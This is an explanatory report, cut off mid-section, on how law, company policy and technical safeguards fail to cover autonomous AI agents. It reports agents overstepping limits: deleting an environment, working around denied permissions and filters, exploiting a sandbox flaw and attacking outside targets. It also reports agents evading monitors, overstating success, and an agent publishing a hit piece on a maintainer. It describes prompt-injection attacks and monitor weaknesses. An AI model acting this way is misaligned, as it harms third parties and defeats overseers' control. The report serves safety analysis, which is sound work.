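# Which risks of autonomous AI agents existing law, company policy and technical safeguards leave uncovered

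## What autonomous agents are and what is meant to limit their risks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human involvement, taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Someone might ask an agent to book the cheapest suitable flight, or to find and fix a bug in a company's software, and leave it to work out the steps. People and companies now use agents widely to write software, run parts of a business and handle everyday errands.

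Most agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of system that powers a chatbot such as ChatGPT, but the software around the model is different. A chatbot's model replies to a message, then produces nothing more until the person writes again. In an agent, the software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model's output specifies an action, the software carries it out and feeds the result back in, and the model produces the next action. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The whole series of steps is the agent's action sequence.

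A chatbot usually causes harm only when a person acts on its output. If it writes malicious code, nobody suffers until someone runs the code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can do the damage directly, for instance by breaking into a website. Many existing safeguards depend on a person who can notice that an answer is wrong, decline to act on it, and be held responsible for the result if they do act.

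### Four properties and a scale of autonomy

Researchers disagree about what exactly counts as an agent. Staufer and colleagues, who documented 30 widely used products, drew four properties from earlier work and required a system to have all of them:

- Autonomy: the system can do most of a task by itself and make decisions of some consequence without constant input from its user.
- Complex goals: it can take a broad objective, such as "make money", and break it into smaller ones. As a working test, the researchers asked for at least three tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a search or a payment) without step-by-step instructions.
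- Action on its environment: it can change things outside the conversation, which in practice means that it can write to a computer as well as read from one, and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it can cope with vague instructions and with new tasks related to the ones it already does.

The definition's threshold of three tool calls is low, so it includes fairly modest products. The Index leaves out tools that only do coding or legal analysis, to concentrate on the agents with the broadest impact, but a coding tool with the four properties is still an agent.

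Legislators have mostly not tried to define autonomous AI agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven laws, official guidelines and other frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. Where existing laws cover agents at all, they do so under broader categories such as "AI system".

Autonomy is the property that matters most for safeguards, and it comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most convenient scale, based on the role left to the user.

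| The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and suggests next steps | Plan and direct all of the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks in parallel | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work over long periods, asking for views along the way | Give feedback, pause the work and request changes, often without a way to take over directly |
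| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent | Supply what is missing, accept or reject |
| Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

Staufer and colleagues set their threshold at the collaborator level. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Osmond and Jego object to treating autonomy as a sliding scale at all. They see the real change as structural, from a single reply to a loop with tools attached, and argue that a law covering only the upper levels of a scale would exempt systems that already carry the risk. That warning seems right for people drafting laws, but the objection applies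 less to Feng and colleagues' scale, which assumes the loop and measures how much say the user keeps while it runs.

How long an agent can usefully keep running the loop depends on its ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task an agent is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

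The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another. If the same margin applies to the newest tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The tasks are also mostly in software, and an agent fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Even so, an agent at the low end of that range can finish more than a working day of expert labour, and a user who checks only at the end must review all of it at once.

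### Two incidents

In mid-December 2025, a customer system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the system ran. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that in this case the engineers had not asked for a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

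Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. In a public reply the next day, it blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that the outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers inquired about it. Amazon also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. Amazon's description of the outage's size is more exact than some later retellings. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), for example, describes a regional outage, but the reports concern a single service within a region.

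The two accounts of the cause are closer than they sound. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence. It told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A person with those permissions could have deleted the same environment. But Amazon's remedy included mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, the same check that its employees said the engineers had skipped.

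In the other case, in February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the request as a matter of routine. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explained that coding agents had been flooding the project with poor contributions, and that it now required a human who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code. The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own machine.

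At first nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh pieced together its public activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog, and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours in. After six days the operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the article or read it before publication. In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduced on his site, the operator called the whole thing "a kind of social experiment". The operator had supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

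Nobody can verify the statement. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without instruction, 20% that its owner directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was doing the posting, but much weaker evidence about whose idea the article was. The file that set the agent's character contained only plain-English instructions, such as to have strong opinions and not stand down, with no trick for getting around a model's safety training. Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a public answer, which he thinks worked. The agent published an apology, and its account became inactive after he asked for it to be shut down.

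Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as its developer's choice, but in both incidents the people running the agent changed it. Kiro asked first by default, but the engineer's permissions let it go further. MJ Rathbun brought comments to its owner, who told it to stop asking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions that reproduces the operator-to-observer scale, repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. MJ Rathbun was not fully autonomous by design, since its owner could message it at any time, but by the owner's own account they were barely involved during the three days at issue.

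### The parties, and an example

One agent usually involves several people and companies. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The agent provider builds a model into an agent product and supplies it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work under its own authority. The user is whoever gives the agent a task, often an employee of the deployer and sometimes another agent. A third party, such as Shambaugh, is anyone affected by the agent who has no contract with its deployer, agent provider or model developer.

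One company can fill more than one role, as Amazon did when its engineers used Kiro, but the roles are often split. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so many agent providers build on a model that another company trained. A deployer can also in effect become a provider. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer who takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database, without the model's developer having any part in those decisions.

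An invented case makes it easier to compare the safeguards. A parts company runs an ordering agent that a software vendor built on another company's model. The parts company is the deployer, the vendor is the agent provider, and the company that trained the model is the model developer. The agent may place orders of up to €5,000 each. One night, an email from a fraudulent supplier misleads the agent, and by morning it has placed 40 orders of €4,900 each. The parts company loses €196,000, even though every order was within the agent's limit.

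If the same email had misled a chatbot, the chatbot would have made a bad recommendation, and an employee would have had to act on it 40 times to cause the same damage. When agents place orders or carry out transactions, there may also be no way to undo them and no obvious safe state to return to, Gardhouse and Oueslati note.

### The safeguards and three kinds of gap

The tools that might have prevented that loss, or might decide who bears it, are of very different kinds:

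- Safety filters and tests screen what goes into and comes out of a model, or probe it for dangerous answers before release.
- Human approval, spending limits and stop buttons keep a person in control of what an agent does.
- Identification and logs connect an action to a particular agent and to the people behind it.
- Company policies include safety frameworks, in which model developers publish which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them, and the documents of agent providers, most of whom share little about safety.
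- Incident reporting obliges or invites companies to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, including, in some cases, during testing and internal use.
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, with duties that depend mainly on a system's purpose and risk.
- Newer rules and guidance in Asia, Britain and the United States address agents by name.
- Civil liability determines who pays for harm.
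- Criminal and contract law attach consequences to what people do and agree to, and often depend on what someone intended.

Laws, company policies and technical safeguards can fail to cover a risk for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. Where none of them applies, someone has to write a new rule. Shambaugh thought he had found such a gap. After the article appeared, he called for policy to identify agents and trace them to the people responsible for running them.

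An ill-fitting rule applies to agents but is based on an assumption that is untrue of them. For example, the ordering agent's limit on each order would work well against a single reckless purchase, but a large loss could also come from many small orders. Lowering the limit would only increase the number of orders needed to lose the same amount, so the fix is to limit something else, such as the total spent in a night.

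A rule is unapplied when its content is suitable but it is not yet in force, or nobody carries it out or enforces it. If Amazon's employees are right, a second person's approval was already normal practice when Kiro deleted the environment, but the engineers went ahead without it.

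## Safety filters and tests built for single replies

Developers built the first language model safety tools for chatbots. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its input and output text, and test it by grading its answers one at a time. Developers also use all three tools on agents, but each tool relies on an assumption that holds for a single reply but often fails for a sequence of actions.

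### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them or answering safely. The model learns how to respond to individual requests, so the method relies on the harm being evident in the request itself.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks the result with harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests published at its release in September, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them. With the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat app, the rate rose to 99.53%. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.)

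Anthropic also tested the model with access to tools. As a coding agent, it was given 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, each ten times. In a separate test, it controlled a computer in a closed environment and was given 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse. Anthropic switched off its extra filters for all these tests, so the scores below mainly reflect what the models learned in training.

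| Model | Harmless responses to harmful single requests | Malicious coding requests refused | Legitimate coding requests completed | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.71% |

All four models scored lower with tools than in conversation, as one would expect if refusal carries over only partly. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the prompts differ between the tests and a reply can count as harmless without being a refusal. A better experiment would give the same model the same requests with and without tools. The effect of tools also seems to vary by task, since Opus 5 was the worst of the four at refusing malicious coding requests and the best at refusing harmful computer tasks.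 Still, Fable 5.1 failed to refuse one in seven of the harmful computer tasks, which is a poor score even without a comparison to conversation.

Stricter training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also turned down more legitimate ones. Similarly, in the table, Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious coding requests and completed the most legitimate ones, while Sonnet 5 completed the fewest legitimate ones.

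Length is another difficulty. When Anthropic's reviewers read long conversations with Fable 5.1, they found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. An agent's sequence of actions can be far longer than any of those conversations. Refusal training also doesn't help with the parts company's ordering agent, because the company asked it to order parts and nobody made a harmful request.

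### Filters on what goes in and comes out

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model called a classifier, that checks the user's message or the model's reply and blocks it if it resembles forbidden content. Fable 5.1's filters check mainly for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. When a filter is triggered, an older Claude model can answer instead.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and explains that filters suit chatbots because a model that takes one input and produces one output has only two points to guard. An agent also keeps a memory, uses tools and exchanges messages with other agents, and its actions can combine to cause harm even if it was authorized to take each one.

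The ordering agent's 40 orders are an example. The first is an ordinary purchase of parts, within the agent's limit and with no forbidden text, so a filter checking it alone would be right to pass it. The fortieth looks just like the first. The signs of trouble are the number of orders, the hour, the shared supplier and the total spent, and no single order contains them. A more accurate filter would not help, because the text it checks does not include this information.

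Anthropic has run into the same difficulty in its tests for covert political influence. Its newest test runs ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, with a simulated user who gradually reveals the purpose. Many of the requests look like everyday office work, such as editing text or sorting posts, so Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure, even if the model stops before the end.

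Chu describes attacks in which a document corrupts an agent's memory during one session and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect in either session. Chu also offers a theorem that a safeguard on one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another part. The theorem covers only confined attacks, and real attacks may leave traces in several places. It is still sound advice on where to put safeguards, because a filter on the conversation will not protect the memory.

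### Tests that grade one answer at a time

Before release, developers give a model thousands of prompts and grade each answer. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates the whole method with published results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model now of historical interest only. The testers gave the model somebody's email address and counted how often its replies revealed it. The rate was 0% without pressure from the tester, then 51% and 84% as the pressure increased. Galdon Clavell and colleagues convert each rate into a severity and base the grade on the worst one, which gave the model an E on a scale from A to E. Using the worst result is a good rule because an average would have hidden how the protection collapsed under light pressure.

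But this test checks only the reply for the address. An agent could email the address to a stranger, then leave it out of its reply to the user, and the test would count no leak.

High scores on single answers can also mislead people about long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance rises to about 90%, and reaching 99% would take 99.99% accuracy per step.

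The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes one. Real agents fix many of their mistakes, so 37% is too pessimistic for tasks like writing code, where a failed test reveals the error and the agent can try again. The figure is more accurate for payments and sent messages, which nobody can reliably take back.

Tests can instead grade what the agent did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the company's models in realistic workplace software, including email, sales and project management, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. Unauthorised transactions, the category closest to the ordering agent's mistake, had the highest rate for both models, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8%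 for Astra.

Those rates are for models without the default instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask for approval. With those instructions, Sol's overall rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, so these numbers don't estimate how often things go wrong in an ordinary office. But they do measure the right thing, and a test of single answers would have missed most of it.

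Tests of this kind still cover only one task at a time. In a survey whose search ran to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up from one session to the next. One person classified all the papers, so the survey's exact counts are uncertain, but a few misclassified papers are less likely to explain why no such benchmark turned up at all.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

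In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An attacker might, for example, send an email containing an instruction to forward private messages to an outsider. The language model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and it has to work out which one it should take instructions from.

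Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies a web page, file or message that the agent reads while working for someone else. Direct injection resembles the problem that refusal training was meant for. In indirect injection, the user is innocent and the hidden instruction may look harmless. Forwarding a message, for example, is normal for an agent and becomes harmful only because of who asked for it. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an infected email make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

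Indirect attacks have succeeded more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's automated tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a real breach. For Astra, OpenAI reports about 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones.

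The security company Gray Swan runs the main outside comparison, using some 1,800 attacks that worked in public competitions. After 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in an estimated 1.0% of cases and against Astra in 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two companies' set-ups differ slightly, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact ratio. Scores also depend on the set of attacks. Opus 5 scored 2.0% at its release, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in Anthropic's September report, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

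Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can create a false sense of security, so it also tests with automated attackers that learn from earlier attempts and, for browsing, with a set of attacks first developed against an older model. The protections in these tests are probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browsing, a second classifier also blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take.

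| Fable 5.1's task | Successful attempts, unprotected | Scenarios breached, unprotected | Successful attempts, protected | Scenarios breached, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

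The attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and computer scenario and ten at each browsing scenario. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but prevented any success in only two scenarios out of 38. The drop in successful attempts matters if an attacker has a single chance, but the number of scenarios protected matters more if the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic considers this test harsher than reality because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it attacked, and a real attacker would risk detection with every attempt. That is fair, although Anthropic also notes that an attacker can make many attempts at once by sending one email to a thousand inboxes.

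In the harder coding test, a filter designed to stop users from misusing a chatbot unexpectedly left the agent more exposed to somebody else's instructions. This cybersecurity filter flagged about 64% of requests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On Gray Swan's list, the handover made no measurable difference, so the effect depends on the attack. The coding result is still a good reason to test safeguards together.

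Progress has still been fast. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it controlled a computer without safeguards, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. In the comparable test of Fable 5.1 seven months later, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. However, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

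Even a perfect defence against prompt injection might not have protected the parts company. If the fraudulent supplier's email told the agent to place 40 orders, that was prompt injection, and a probe might have caught it. If the email only claimed, falsely, that a vital part was about to run out, it contained no instruction, and the agent itself decided to place the orders.

### Checks on whole action sequences

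When harm comes from a sequence of actions, a monitor should check the whole sequence. By the tenth order, a monitor with access to the ordering agent's history could detect ten purchases just under the limit, all placed that night with the supplier that had sent the email. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose such checks for hospitals in *AGENTSAFE*. In their example, an agent meant to summarise one patient's record starts querying the whole database. The monitor compares the agent's actions with its assigned goal and halts the agent.

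OpenAI now runs such monitoring on all of Astra's tool use, both for customers and inside the company. The monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's actions, their results and the reasoning the agent writes out before acting. OpenAI calls the computing cost significant but gives no figure.

OpenAI had each model redo the last part of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff to test what the monitor would flag. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as serious, against 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, a user had asked for an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available across the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval of individual actions. Because changing settings is an ordinary step in such a job, the monitor could detect only with the original request that the helper had far more power than it needed.

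Because serious cases are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will usually catch all 10, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. A company could have people review 1,000 flagged actions out of a million. If each alarm stops the agent, false alarms are more disruptive, because they accumulate over a long task just as errors do. About one in ten harmless 100-step tasks would be interrupted.

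Judging by OpenAI's numbers, a monitor that looks only for serious cases can probably do better than this. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's tasks as serious, so even if every flag was wrong, its false alarm rate per task could not have been much higher than that. Milder flags, for things like overstated success, came up in 13.62% of tasks. If a company sent all of those to a human reviewer, the reviewer would soon stop reading them.

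A monitor also has to recognise misbehaviour in the activity it observes. OpenAI found that highly destructive behaviour can usually be detected from an agent's actions alone, but deliberately poor work is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. The agent's written reasoning can help, but Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Astra also sometimes evaded detection when testers told it to. OpenAI therefore relies first on the model's own behaviour and treats monitoring as a second layer.

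### Restricted permissions and isolation

Permissions limit the damage even if nobody notices a problem. Khan and colleagues propose giving an agent access only to what its task requires and having ordinary software outside the model allow or deny each action. Their hospital agent can read patient records but cannot change them or issue a prescription. The parts company could have limited its agent to approved suppliers, which would have stopped all 40 orders if the fraudster was not on the list. But an employee would then have to handle every purchase from a new supplier.

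AI agents sometimes look for a way around a denied action. In one OpenAI test, the models Sol and Astra met barriers such as an "access denied" message while working on office tasks. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. In a second test, after another AI model had rejected a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get past the rejection 5% of the time and Astra never did. The stakes in the first test were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off other controls that might have stopped the attempts. Even so, a permission that blocks only the obvious route is weak protection against an agent that looks for others. Anthropic saw similar behavior in its own daily use of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases, the model worked around a filter or a faulty permission check, or started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. It did so to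 finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal.

Isolation goes further and removes the connection itself, so the agent cannot misuse it. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no path to sensitive systems. An experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI published with Astra's results, shows why an instruction is a poor substitute. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with a real connection.

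That is true only while the sandbox contains the model. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 caught the model using a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it, then discovered that the previous model had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Many agents could not do their jobs in full isolation. The ordering agent has to read suppliers' messages and spend money. The company could split the work between two agents, so that one reads the emails and passes on only part numbers and quantities, and the other places the orders without seeing the emails. Hidden instructions in an email would then have no direct path to the payment account, though a false quantity would still get through.

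## Human approval, spending limits and stop buttons

Permissions and sandboxes restrict an agent even when no one is watching. The other common safeguard is a person who approves actions, sets limits or presses stop, and it works only as well as that person pays attention and anticipates problems.

### What triggers a request, and how users turn requests off

The software around the model asks for approval by holding a proposed action, showing it to the user and waiting for an answer. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found that three, all used through a text terminal, ask before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no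 easy way to step in before they finish.

On platforms for building business agents, people mostly exercise control while designing the agent. Six of the indexed products can then run whenever a new email arrives or a database changes, without anyone involved in the task. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but its automatically triggered agents can work without it. The parts company's ordering agent is also triggered automatically and acts on suppliers' emails at night.

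Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of how users get around approval. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The user saw the text of the command, which often gives little indication of its effect. An instruction to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of a customer database.

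Users can approve actions in advance by writing a rule or clicking "don't ask again", or bypass the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an advance rule by June 2026. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. A rule that allows Python covers actions that the user had not foreseen and the agent had not yet proposed when the rule was written.

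In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and team accounts. A classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option that, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, hands final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

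### How supervision changes with experience

People give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

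Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The figures fit that account, though Anthropic concedes that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users interrupted for rather mundane reasons, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

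A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are approving without paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex, but a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless. The rejection rate for plans, which Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, is more informative, at 39%. Some of the difference is probably taste, because a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does. But a plan also shows them where the steps are leading, which a single command usually does not.

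Code review results are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to public software projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

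Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who trusted the agents for good reason would still inspect the code just as closely. But I expect better code would also attract fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), an analysis of the same data, found no significant decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. To separate habit from justified trust, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers find.

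### How many errors people catch

Anthropic commissioned an experiment on human approval before changing its default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

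The testers were not working on their own projects, and people would probably be more careful with their own files. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote. Still, the prompts contained plainly dangerous commands, and even in the best result, testers let five out of six of them through.

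Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% stopped by the automated check alone, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands it missed. This assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way with a second check in place. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the automated check let through.

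Errors in finished work are harder to see than dangerous commands. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the basic checks provided, which participants knew were incomplete. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

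Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required, but many ran a general check that could not reveal the particular fault. In five cases they produced evidence of the fault without realising what it meant. Programming skill helped participants fix the defects, but frequent use of agents did not.

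Seeing a failure may make people more careful only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The overall success rate, however, rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the gain. A company could try similar feedback by planting known errors in its agents' work and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

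### Five hours of review a day

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take five hours a day, so one employee could not supervise two such agents. Thirty seconds is also a short time to spot a subtle problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

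Many organisations limit how long agents work without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compares agents by accuracy alone could misjudge how many reviewers to hire.

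People could spend less time on approvals by reviewing only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about five in every 600 actions, which would take two and a half minutes to review at 30 seconds each. But the estimate came from an AI model that looked at actions one at a time, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. For an agent that sends messages or spends money all day, the share of irreversible actions would be much larger.

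Every order the ordering agent places belongs on the list. The parts company's staff have time to review 40 orders, which would take 20 minutes, but they are asleep when the agent places them, so the orders would have to wait until morning. That is probably acceptable for routine parts, and it would let a buyer review the orders together. A buyer who sees 40 orders for one supplier side by side is more likely to suspect something than one who answers 40 separate prompts.

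Anthropic argues that lawmakers should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules based on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiments support its objection to mandatory approval. Its preferred standard is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as being in a position to intervene when an agent works overnight.

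### Random checks and spending caps

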